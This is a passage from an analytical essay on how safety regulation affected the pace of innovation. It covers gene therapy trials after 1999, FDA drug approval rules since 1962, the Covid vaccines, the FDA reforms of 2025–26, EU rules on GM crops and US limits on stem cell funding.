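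Wilson's team couldn't interest companies in OTC deficiency in the early 1990s, years before anyone died in a trial, because the disease was too rare to be profitable. Hanna and colleagues think the approval of Glybera brought investors back, and new trials did rise steeply from 2012. But they infer the connection from the timing, and Glybera was not a commercial success. It cost about €1.1 million per patient, the French health authority recommended against it, and the German one could not quantify its benefit. If the approval encouraged investors, it probably did so by showing that a regulator would approve a gene therapy.

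The third explanation, that the vectors were not good enough, has the best evidence, because the problem existed before the deaths. Researchers had run about 30 trials for cystic fibrosis by early 2004 without an obvious benefit to patients. Edelstein and colleagues wrote that SCID was the only group of diseases in which gene therapy had produced lasting and meaningful benefit. The first of those results came out in 2000, so the experiments in the boom of the 1990s mostly didn't work. The boom might well have ended even without Gelsinger's death, because funders would have lost patience.

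If vectors were the obstacle, newer ones should have played a large part in the recovery. The two that mattered most were adeno-associated virus (AAV) and lentiviral vectors. AAV, which is unrelated to adenovirus despite its name, provokes less inflammation and can keep a gene working for years in cells that rarely divide. Lentiviral vectors, derived from HIV, insert genes into chromosomes as other retroviruses do, but less often near the switches that control genes. The next table compares the trials that Edelstein and colleagues had found by January 2004 with those the compilers added by February 2016.

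| Vector | Trials to January 2004 | Share | Trials added by February 2016 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older retroviruses | 254 | 28% | 184 | 13% |
| Adenovirus | 240 | 26% | 277 | 20% |
| AAV | 19 | 2% | 136 | 10% |
| Lentivirus | at most 23 | under 3% | at least 111 | 8–9% |

AAV and lentiviral vectors rose from under 5% of trials to 17–19% of those added later. Researchers cut back on the older retroviruses but kept using adenovirus, mainly in other kinds of treatment. So better vectors were a substantial part of the recovery, though not all of it.

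The cause of the second drop, from 2009 to 2012, is unclear. Hanna and colleagues attribute the falls in trial numbers to reports of patients being harmed, and the report on the London leukaemia came out in September 2008. But the financial crisis came in the same months, and the EU began applying new rules for gene and cell therapies that December. The dates fit all three explanations equally well.

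The most plausible explanation is that the deaths and the holds determined when trial numbers fell, while the weakness of the vectors largely determined how long they stayed level. Lost investment probably made the stagnation worse. The formal holds lasted months for most trials, so they can account for only a small part of a slump that lasted about a decade.

### What safer vectors owed to the slump

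Researchers invented the main alternative vectors before the slump, so their invention did not depend on a halt. HIV-derived vectors had been developed by the mid-1990s, and AAV was already in human trials by 2004.

The leukaemias did show what to fix. By locating the vectors in the DNA of the patients' cancer cells, researchers learned that the virus's enhancers could activate a gene tens of thousands of letters away. Vector designers then removed the enhancers and used milder switches to turn on the added gene. This knowledge came from patients already treated and from laboratory work that the holds didn't restrict.

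At Penn, research continued while trials stopped. The FDA's proceedings concerned Wilson's right to test treatments on people, and his laboratory stayed open. It studied the immune reaction that had killed Gelsinger, and in the early 2000s it isolated new types of AAV. One of them, AAV9, carries the gene in Zolgensma, a treatment for spinal muscular atrophy that the FDA approved in 2019. Laboratories that had waited out the recombinant DNA moratorium also came back to better tools, but gene therapy took far longer to catch up because the tool it lacked was the treatment itself.

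Researchers could discover some of the risks only with time. The six leukaemias in the SCID trials appeared between 2 and 14 years after treatment. In a related disease, ADA-SCID, doctors used the same kind of retrovirus for years without a case of leukaemia, and Europe approved a treatment based on it, Strimvelis. *Delivering genes with human immunodeficiency virus-derived vehicles* recounts that in October 2020 the treatment's owner announced that a patient had developed leukaemia, although it was not yet clear that the virus had caused it. A review period of a year or two could not have revealed a risk like this, however strict the reviewers were.

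### Recent deaths and faster responses

Elevidys, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, uses AAV to deliver a shortened muscle gene to boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In 2025 two boys who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it, and a man died in a trial of another Sarepta treatment with the same type of vector. Drug Discovery News' *Weekly Rundown* reported that the FDA intensified its scrutiny after the third death. In July the agency asked the company to stop all shipments. Sarepta refused at first, then agreed, and within about a week the FDA let it resume supplying boys who could still walk. In November the FDA limited the treatment to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning for liver damage.

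Like Gelsinger's, these deaths all followed a very large dose of virus into the bloodstream, but the response was far narrower. One reason is that doctors could identify the patients at greatest risk, whereas in 1999 nobody knew why one volunteer had died and another had recovered. Another is that regulators now have to weigh the danger against the benefits of treatments that work. The FDA had approved 48 cell and gene therapies by December 2025, according to the *ARM Letter to Senate Aging Committee for Rare Disease Hearing* (2026) from the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group. In 1999 it had approved no treatment that delivered a gene, so halting trials took no approved treatment away from patients outside them.

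The FDA has also made it easier to treat patients whose mutations are almost unique. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a disorder closely related to OTC deficiency. They used a gene editor designed to correct his particular mutation and delivered it in tiny fat particles instead of a virus. The FDA gave permission within a week, whereas Wilson's team had waited six months, from April to October 1996. The two reviews aren't fully comparable, because Wilson had proposed a trial in nearly healthy adults and KJ was gravely ill. In November 2025 the agency's leaders proposed a "plausible mechanism" pathway for such cases. A developer could win approval after treating only a few patients, if the treatment targets the known cause of the disease and the patients clearly improve.

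Gene therapy for Gelsinger's own disease, OTC deficiency, has progressed more slowly. By 2021 the company Ultragenyx had treated 11 people in a trial without serious safety problems, according to a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. In June 2026, almost 27 years after Gelsinger died, *Groundbreaking Gene Therapy Study Shows Positive Results for Patients* (Meyer, 2026) reported good results for a gene therapy for the disease.

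The field therefore recovers faster from official halts than it used to. It is less certain that investors return as quickly. The American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy (ASGCT, 2025) counted 79 new gene therapy trials in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 117 in the whole of 1999 by the journal's count. In that quarter of 2025, deals among gene therapy companies fell by 20% because financing was short. The shortage came months before the FDA stopped Elevidys, so a later fall in investment would not necessarily be a result of the deaths.

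Companies also now complain more about what evidence the FDA will accept than about halts. BioSpace's *UniQure's Delay, REGENXBIO's Rejection Explained, Sarepta's Ingram Steps Down, More* reports that in 2026 the agency rejected a treatment from Regenxbio and told uniQure to run another trial of its Huntington's disease treatment, in which some patients would have sham surgery. Another trial like that can mean years more spending before a small company has anything to sell, even if no regulator ever halts its work.

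## What drug approval rules did to the pace of new medicines

The FDA's demand for convincing trials, which gene therapy companies now complain about, dates from a 1962 law that covers every new medicine sold in the US. Drugs are the main example of pre-market approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator accepts evidence that it is safe, or safe and effective. Economists have argued about the effect of the 1962 law for more than fifty years. They know exactly when the law passed and can easily count the new drugs each year, but other things changed at about the same time.

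### The laws of 1938 and 1962

In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold the mixture without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. The FDA had 60 days to object and could extend this to 180 days. If it did not object in that time, the company could sell the drug.

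The drug industry still boomed under this early rule. By the end of the 1950s, companies were launching more than 50 drugs a year with new active ingredients. As with reactors, the important tightening of the rules came when the industry was already large.

The campaign for a stricter law began with complaints about drug prices. In hearings from 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver heard that companies were patenting minor variants of old drugs and promoting them with exaggerated claims. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) doubts that Congress would have acted without the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide. It never went on sale in the US because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking for more evidence. But according to the Embryo Project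 Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, about 20,000 American patients had taken it in an unregulated trial. Both houses of Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments unanimously in October 1962.

The amendments made these main changes:

- Companies had to provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug had the effect they claimed for it.
- A company could sell a drug only once the FDA had said yes. The law gave the agency 180 days to decide, but nothing happened if it took longer.
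- Before testing a drug on people, a company had to show the FDA its animal results and its plan for the trial, which the agency could stop.

The 1962 drug amendments were an odd response to thalidomide, since the old safety law had already kept the drug off the US market and the main new requirement was proof of effectiveness. Only the new controls on trials addressed what had gone wrong in the US.

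The two laws moved the burden of proof to the company in stages. Before 1938, the government had to show that a drug already on sale broke the law. From 1938, the company had to supply evidence of safety, but it could sell the drug if the FDA was still undecided at the deadline. From 1962, the company had to wait until the FDA approved the drug.

### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company today first tests a drug in cells and animals, then asks the FDA for permission to test it on people. Here the old default survives, because the trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Three phases follow:

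- Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and looks for a safe dose.
- Phase 2 gives the drug to as many as several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
- Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in several hundred to several thousand patients. The trials on which approval depends are called pivotal trials.

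The company then submits its results, and FDA reviewers normally take up to a year to reach a decision, which is a small part of the total wait. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, write that bringing a drug to market easily takes more than seven years, and that a single pivotal trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million. A careful company would run some of these trials even without a regulator, so regulation does not account for all of this time and money.

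### New drugs before and after 1962

Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose single active ingredient nobody had sold before. Most "other new drugs" are new combinations of old ingredients.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

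To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years 1948–62 and used it to forecast the years that followed:

n = a + bX + cP − kN

In the equation, n is the number of new chemical entities in a year. X (prescriptions sold) and P (spending on doctors) measure the size of the market two years earlier. N is the number of drugs companies have already introduced, and the more there are, the fewer new ones they need. The equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, almost the same as before. The actual number was about 25 lower, and Peltzman attributed the entire gap to the law.

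That conclusion is weakly supported, because it relies on an equation with four coefficients estimated from only fifteen years of data. The equation also omits how hard or expensive drugs were to discover, so the effect of any change in either after 1962 is counted as an effect of the law.

Another problem, which the table's averages don't show, is that launches of new chemical entities had already fallen from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Launches after the law were 61% below the 1951–62 average, but about 40% below the 27. Peltzman's equation treats the earlier slump as a normal market swing and predicts a recovery, but nobody can check whether it would have come without the law.

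### Britain as a comparison

Britain had similar science and milder rules, so it is a better comparison than the American trend before 1962. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, found that the US introduced 1.13 times as many new chemical entities as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. He also found that useful medicines reached American patients later than British ones, a delay called the "drug lag". The lag was much greater for heart drugs than for antibiotics, perhaps because it is easier to prove that an antibiotic works.

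*Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) used this comparison to estimate the cost of regulation. Britain began reviewing the safety of new drugs in 1963 but didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Its scientists read the same journals as American ones, and thalidomide had frightened its doctors and companies at least as much. If the American slowdown had come only from drugs becoming harder to find or companies becoming more cautious, the pace of new drugs should have slowed in Britain too.

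It did. The table shows the inflation-adjusted research spending per new drug implied by their figures, counting only drugs discovered in each country.

| Period | US ($ million, 1963 prices) | Britain ($ million, 1963 prices) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 1962–66 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| 1966–70 | 25.6 | 6.9 |
| 1970–74 | 34.5 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, spending per new drug rose about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. If US spending would have risen as much as Britain's without the law, then the law roughly doubled it. More careful versions of this calculation give a factor between 1.8 and 2.3, which would account for more than a third of the total rise.

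This estimate may be too low, because Britain's new safety reviews may have raised costs there and British companies that hoped to sell in the US had to meet American rules. It may also be too high, because the main calculation treats 1962 as a year under the new law, although President Kennedy signed it in October and launches had already slumped. When Grabowski and colleagues instead measured strictness by the FDA's average approval time, which rose from 7 months in the years before 1962 to 27 months from 1967 on, they got a factor of 1.9, so the result doesn't depend much on how they dated the law.

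British costs then more than doubled in 1970–74, while American costs rose by about a third. The timing suggests that the British requirement for proof of effectiveness had a similar effect, though most drugs launched in those years were already well into development when the requirement began.

A longer wait can also reduce launches for a while, even if companies start as many projects as before. Grabowski and colleagues estimate that the time from first spending to launch grew from 4 years in 1962 to 8 years in 1970. At that rate, with the wait growing by half a year every year, only half the usual number of drugs come out. The effect ends when the wait stops growing, so launches should have recovered in the early 1970s, but they stayed at about 17 a year. The lasting part of the slowdown must have come from higher costs, more failures or fewer projects. In the 1950s about one in three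 drugs that companies tested on people reached the market, but by the early 1970s fewer than one in ten did.

### Whether the missing drugs were worth having

A fall in the number of new drugs isn't a loss if the missing ones didn't work. The FDA's leaders argued in 1974 that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. Many drugs already on the market were poor. The 1962 law also applied to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938, and outside experts reviewed them for effectiveness. By 1984 the agency had dealt with 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, or 31%, ineffective.

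But those products included many combinations and copies. Peltzman used the judgements of hospitals, state welfare agencies and the American Medical Association to rate new chemical entities, and fewer than 10% appeared ineffective, both before and after 1962. New chemical entities introduced in 1957–61 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced in 1967–71 made up 5.5% at the end of theirs. If the law had removed only drugs that nobody needed, the share of sales from new chemical entities should have fallen less.

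Sales are a doubtful measure of quality, because Kefauver's complaint was that advertising sold bad drugs to doctors who couldn't tell the difference. The expert ratings are stronger evidence, and they suggest that the law removed many worthless combinations but also kept out or discouraged a good number of drugs that would have worked. Peltzman estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases, not counting any improvement in safety.

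### What later changes in the rules reveal

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies a fee for each application and use the money to hire reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines. According to GAO, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The legal standard of evidence hadn't changed, so about half of the earlier wait had been time spent in a queue, like the one that formed when reactor applications overwhelmed the Atomic Energy Commission.

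Faster reviews brought a burst of approvals but no lasting increase. The FDA approved 53 new chemical drugs in 1996 and 17 in 2002. One would expect this pattern, because a shorter wait moves each drug's approval forward only once.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the quicker reviews saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even if the faster pace caused all the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew for safety reasons, the loss was at most 56,000 years of life. But the deadlines also had a drawback. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later.

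Long trials can also change which drugs companies look for. A US patent lasts 20 years from the application, and companies usually apply before they start testing on people. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, describe two prostate cancer trials. One, in patients whose cancer had spread, took 3 years because many of them died soon. The other, in patients with early cancer, took 18 years. A company that applied for its patent on the first day of the trial would have 17 years of protected sales left in the first case and 2 in the second, before any extension.

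The researchers found that companies favour shorter trials. There were about twice as many trials for cancers that had spread as for cancers that hadn't. The pattern was much weaker in blood cancers, where the FDA often accepts blood counts and similar measures (called surrogate endpoints) as evidence, so companies don't have to wait to see who survives. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias against long projects. Approval rules are only part of the cause, since longer patents for drugs with long trials would also reduce the bias.

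Medical devices allow a cleaner comparison because the FDA treats different types differently under one law. Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than companies that followed with similar ones. How novel the technology was made little difference. Waits fell when the FDA published clear guidelines on what it required, so the delay was partly due to the FDA working out its own requirements. Small companies were less likely to be the first to seek approval for a new type of device.

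Parker Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved to a less strict category. Compared with similar types whose rules hadn't changed, the reclassified types attracted more new products and more companies, and their rate of serious injuries didn't measurably rise. But the FDA chose these devices because it already had years of reassuring experience with them. The result is therefore good evidence that rules can outlast their purpose, but it doesn't support strong conclusions about loosening rules for a technology that nobody has used before.

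### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by delaying or rejecting a good one. Demanding more evidence makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

Suppose that companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. A trial correctly passes 90% of the good drugs but also passes 2.5% of the useless ones by luck. If the FDA asks for one successful trial, it approves 90 good drugs and about 23 useless ones. If it asks for two, it approves 81 good drugs and about one useless one. (Prasad and Makary give the same odds for a useless drug, 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two.)

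To compare the errors, suppose that each good drug saves 100 lives a year. Each useless drug causes 100 deaths a year, through side effects or because patients take it instead of something better, and doctors take five years to notice that it doesn't work. The second trial takes two years, and a good drug that fails it by bad luck is unavailable for ten years. The table shows the second trial's effect in this case and in one where only 20 of the 1,000 drugs work.

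| Effect of requiring a second trial | 100 drugs work | 20 drugs work |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by keeping out useless drugs | 11,000 | 12,000 |
| Lives lost while good drugs wait | 16,200 | 3,200 |
| Lives lost because good drugs fail | 9,000 | 1,800 |

The second trial causes a net loss of about 14,000 lives when 100 drugs work, but saves about 7,000 when only 20 do. The right amount of evidence therefore depends on how promising the drugs are before the trials and on whether the trials have to run one after the other. If companies run both at once, nobody waits the extra two years, and the second trial saves lives in both cases.

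The FDA gets more blame for approving a harmful drug than for failing to approve a useful one. People harmed by an approved drug can be identified and have doctors and lawyers, while those who die for lack of an unapproved one usually never learn that it could have saved them. President Kennedy gave the FDA's Frances Kelsey a medal for holding back thalidomide. In 1974 the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

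Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's influence rests on its reputation for protecting the public, so the agency guards that reputation carefully. A bad approval damages it and is hard to undo, whereas the agency can approve a delayed drug later. But the same concern can also speed the FDA up. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded its headquarters to demand quicker access to drugs, which made the harm from delay visible. In 1992 the agency introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on the basis of surrogate endpoints and confirm the benefit afterwards.

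### The Covid-19 vaccines

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 11 December. New vaccines had usually taken years. The companies saved time mainly by overlapping steps that normally happen in sequence, and they still ran a large trial, with more than 43,000 people.

- Pfizer and BioNTech planned the large trial while the first small ones were still running, and combined phases 2 and 3.
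- Manufacturers built up production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government took on much of the financial risk, and in July it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA allowed their use.
- FDA staff examined data as they arrived, so the final review took only three weeks.

In normal times, a company waits for each result before paying for the next step, because most drugs fail. This part of the delay comes more from financial caution than from regulation, and regulators alone can't remove it.

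Other delays could not be shortened. The Pfizer trial had to wait for participants to catch Covid, and it ended with 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccinated group. If the virus had been spreading a tenth as fast, collecting those cases would have taken about ten times as long, unless researchers had deliberately infected volunteers. The FDA also wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within weeks. The vaccine's quick development also depended on years of earlier research into related coronaviruses and messenger RNA.

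Some critics thought even three weeks was too long. About 40,000 Americans died of Covid during the final review. An earlier decision could have saved only a small share of them, since few doses were ready and immunity takes weeks to develop. *Peltzman Revisited*, an economic study that returned to Peltzman's question after the pandemic, concludes that the accelerated approval had unprecedented net benefits. Ordinary drugs may not be able to move as fast. No government covers a company's losses if its new blood pressure pill fails, and it may take years to show that the pill prevents heart attacks.

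### The FDA's reforms of 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently tried to shorten both the review and the trials. In October 2025 it awarded the first nine vouchers in a pilot programme, promising decisions within one or two months. According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA’s New Fast Drug Review Plan Comes With Trade-Offs for Pharma* (2025), reviews could otherwise take up to 12 months. A voucher could save up to 11 months of a process that takes more than seven years.

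Martin Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, valued a national priority voucher at $100 million or more. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026) calls the agency's selection of winners opaque. The criteria included lower prices and moving manufacturing to the US, which have little to do with whether a drug works. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, argued that a month or two was too short for a thorough review, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *DIA*. The agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that it awarded 22 in all, and that the health department maintains the pilot is continuing.

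The change to the trials could matter more. The FDA had long interpreted "substantial evidence" to mean two well-controlled trials. In February 2026, Makary and Vinay Prasad, who oversaw vaccines and gene therapies at the agency, announced that the new default would be one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which might come from a related drug or from knowledge of how the drug works. They argue that two trials made sense when companies tested substances they barely understood, but that knowledge of biology now provides much of the reassurance. Their best example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug approved in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, after which national death rates from the disease fell visibly.

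A treatment with a convincing mechanism can also turn out to be harmful. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

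The FDA's June draft guide for companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), is more cautious than the announcement. It states a preference for trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the draft also warns that one trial at the usual statistical threshold may not be enough when the drug already seemed unlikely to work before the trial, as in the second column of the example above.

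The effect on pace will probably be modest. Congress has allowed approvals based on one trial since 1997, and another law firm, Latham & Watkins, thinks the draft largely describes what the FDA already does (*FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*). One developer of cancer drugs told BioSpace that she had never run two trials for an approval since the 1990s (*FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*). The time savings should be largest in fields where two trials are still normal, but only if companies would otherwise have run them one after the other.

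In June the government also launched Operation TrialBlazer, which includes a proposed pilot to start testing drugs on people sooner. One motive is that the US is losing clinical trials to China, according to *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026). In October the FDA announced a more flexible framework for rare diseases. One analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) said it might leave investors with less guesswork.

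The agency has itself created a good deal of uncertainty. In July its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, disowned some policies that Makary had announced in journal articles, including the "plausible mechanism" pathway for very rare mutations. He did so in an unpublished letter to a member of Congress, according to BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements* (2026). Diamantas has since resigned, effective 4 December, and Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. The agency also has more than 1,000 unfilled jobs, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. If Stern's findings on devices apply to drugs, unclear requirements could add back some of the months that the reforms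 are meant to save. A shortage of reviewers could bring back the queues of the 1980s.

### What approval gave in return

The 1962 law made companies produce evidence that they often would not have paid for otherwise. A phase 3 trial is expensive and may show that a drug doesn't work, so a company that could already sell the drug would have little reason to run one. In 2017 the FDA described 22 recent products that had looked promising in phase 2 but failed in phase 3. Fourteen did not work, one was unsafe, and seven were both ineffective and unsafe.

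Approval also makes it easier to sell a good drug. Patients can't judge a medicine by taking it, because many people recover anyway and some side effects are rare. If buyers can't tell good drugs from bad ones, they will pay less for all of them, which hurts the companies with good ones most. Blum and Rubin (2026) point out in *Political interference threatens drug safety standards* that US spending on drug development rose tenfold between the 1980s and 2019, under rules at least as strict as those of the 1960s. Higher spending doesn't necessarily mean more new drugs, and part of the increase paid for the trials themselves. But the increase shows that strict approval rules didn't drive investors out of the industry, perhaps because approval is worth so much to a company that gets it.

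The FDA first allowed the Covid vaccines under emergency powers and did not fully approve Pfizer's until August 2021, which gave pollsters a rare chance to ask people how much approval mattered to them. In a poll by the health research group KFF that June, about three in ten unvaccinated adults said that full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated, though some of them probably wanted a reason to wait. Institutions did act on the approval, and the Pentagon ordered vaccination for all troops the next day. Grabowski and colleagues measured what a new drug cost, which can show that the 1962 law slowed the industry but not whether it left patients worse off. Peltzman tried to measure the effect on patients but left out safety, which is part of what people trust the FDA to check.

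## Whether a slowdown lasts when work can move or rules are loosened

A slowdown that looks permanent could still end if the work moves to a country that allows it, or if the government loosens its rules, sometimes under pressure from the industry they restrict. The US drug law of 1962 is still in force, and companies can't escape it by moving their research abroad, because it controls what they may sell to American patients. Many other rules are easier to avoid by moving.

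### Genetically modified crops in the US and Europe

US farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops have an added gene that lets them survive a weedkiller or makes them poisonous to insects. The EU approved several too, including an insect-resistant maize in 1998, but it approved no more between October 1998 and May 2004. Companies kept applying during this halt, which no law imposed, but several governments refused to approve anything until the EU had stricter rules on labelling GM food and tracing it through the supply chain.

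The EU adopted those rules and resumed approvals, but mostly for imported food and animal feed. It didn't approve another crop for planting until 2010, when it accepted a potato that the German company BASF had developed for industrial starch. BASF gave up on the potato in 2012 because of public and political opposition, and moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. Since 2015, EU countries have been able to ban the planting of GM crops that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so.

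The halt lasted less than six years, but the slowdown in planting is now in its third decade. US farmers planted about 20 million hectares of GM crops in 1998, 48 million in 2004 and 71 million in 2019. In the EU, which has well over half as much arable land, farmers planted about 0.1 million hectares in 2019, nearly all of it in Spain, and were still growing the maize approved in 1998.

Applied research also declined. Applications for field trials in the EU fell by about three quarters between 1998 and 2002, and in a survey the European Commission published in 2003, 61% of companies said they had cancelled GM research in the previous four years. Basic research held up better. Emmanuelle Charpentier was working in Sweden in 2012 when she and the American biochemist Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, now the most widely used tool for editing genes. The rules don't explain the whole decline,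 because European supermarkets had begun to drop GM ingredients by 1999 to satisfy their customers. Companies would have had trouble selling GM food in Europe even if governments had kept approving it.

*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) also reports that complying with the EU's rules often pushes development costs to several tens of millions of euros, which in practice only large multinationals can afford. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the same rules covered gene-edited plants, even those with small changes that could have arisen naturally. Researchers in more than 35 countries now work on such plants. About ten varieties are approved for sale, in the US, Japan, Canada, China and the Philippines.

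The EU has now loosened the rules for many gene-edited plants. Under a law adopted on 17 June 2026, officials will treat a gene-edited plant like any other if they find that it has only a limited number of changes, of a kind conventional breeding could have produced. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the old GM rules, according to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026).

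This loosening came late. Negotiations took more than eight years, according to Crop Biotech Update's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026), though that must include the debate before the 2023 formal proposal. The European Commission says the new rules will apply from 17 July 2028, almost thirty years after the halt began. The rules will do little for the crops that the halt kept out. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports that plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or kill insects can't get the lighter treatment, and these make up nearly all the GM crops grown elsewhere.

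Europe's slowdown was long but mostly local. The worldwide area of GM crops nearly tripled during the halt, from 28 to 81 million hectares, and reached 190 million in 2019. Wheat is an exception. In 2004 the US company Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat, partly because buyers in Europe and Japan were likely to refuse it. No country approved a GM wheat for planting until Argentina did in 2020. US farmers export a large share of their wheat for people to eat, whereas most GM maize and soya goes into animal feed, which Europe kept importing. A large importer can slow a product in other countries if producers there depend on selling to it.

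### US limits on stem cell funding

In 1998 James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Many people objected to the research because obtaining the cells destroys an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that laboratories keep growing from a single source), but not on new ones. This left 21 lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the old lines, which made them less useful for treating patients. Researchers could still use private or state money for new lines, but anyone who also had federal grants needed a separate laboratory for that work.

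Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect through citations. They separately counted the papers by US and foreign authors that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells. They did the same for 51 papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had also made the breakthrough in that field in 1998, and the policy didn't affect it, so the comparison accounts for any general shift of science away from the US.

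In simplified form, the calculation is

E = (S after ÷ S before) ÷ (R after ÷ R before)

S is the number of US papers on stem cells divided by the number of foreign ones, and R is the same ratio for RNA interference. Suppose US and foreign authors each publish 100 stem cell papers a year before the policy. After it, US authors publish 120 a year and foreign authors publish 200, so S falls from 1 to 0.6. If R doesn't change, E is 0.6, which means US research is 40% below its expected level even though US authors are publishing more than before.

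The shortfall was about 51% in 2001 and 59% in 2002–03, but only 29% in 2004–07. By 2007 Furman and colleagues could no longer detect one. Researchers at the top 25 US universities recovered almost completely, and the shortfall was smaller for papers with foreign co-authors than for purely American ones. Harvard and other leading universities raised private money. State governments also promised a lot of money, but they made their first grants in December 2005, after the recovery had begun.

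These percentages probably overstate how much research the US lost. If 20 of the 100 US projects in the example move abroad, the ratio becomes 80 to 120. That is a shortfall of 33%, although US research has fallen by only 20% and world research hasn't fallen at all. A policy announced in August also can't explain most of the shortfall in 2001, because papers take six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute that year's shortfall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration stopped reviewing grant applications. This is plausible, but it would mean part of the effect came from waiting for a rule.

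Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found no significant effect on the total amount of US research. They looked at where each paper's authors worked, and grouped other countries by whether their laws or customs restricted embryonic stem cell research.

| Share of papers | Human embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
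|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with restrictive policies | 11% | 28% | 25% |

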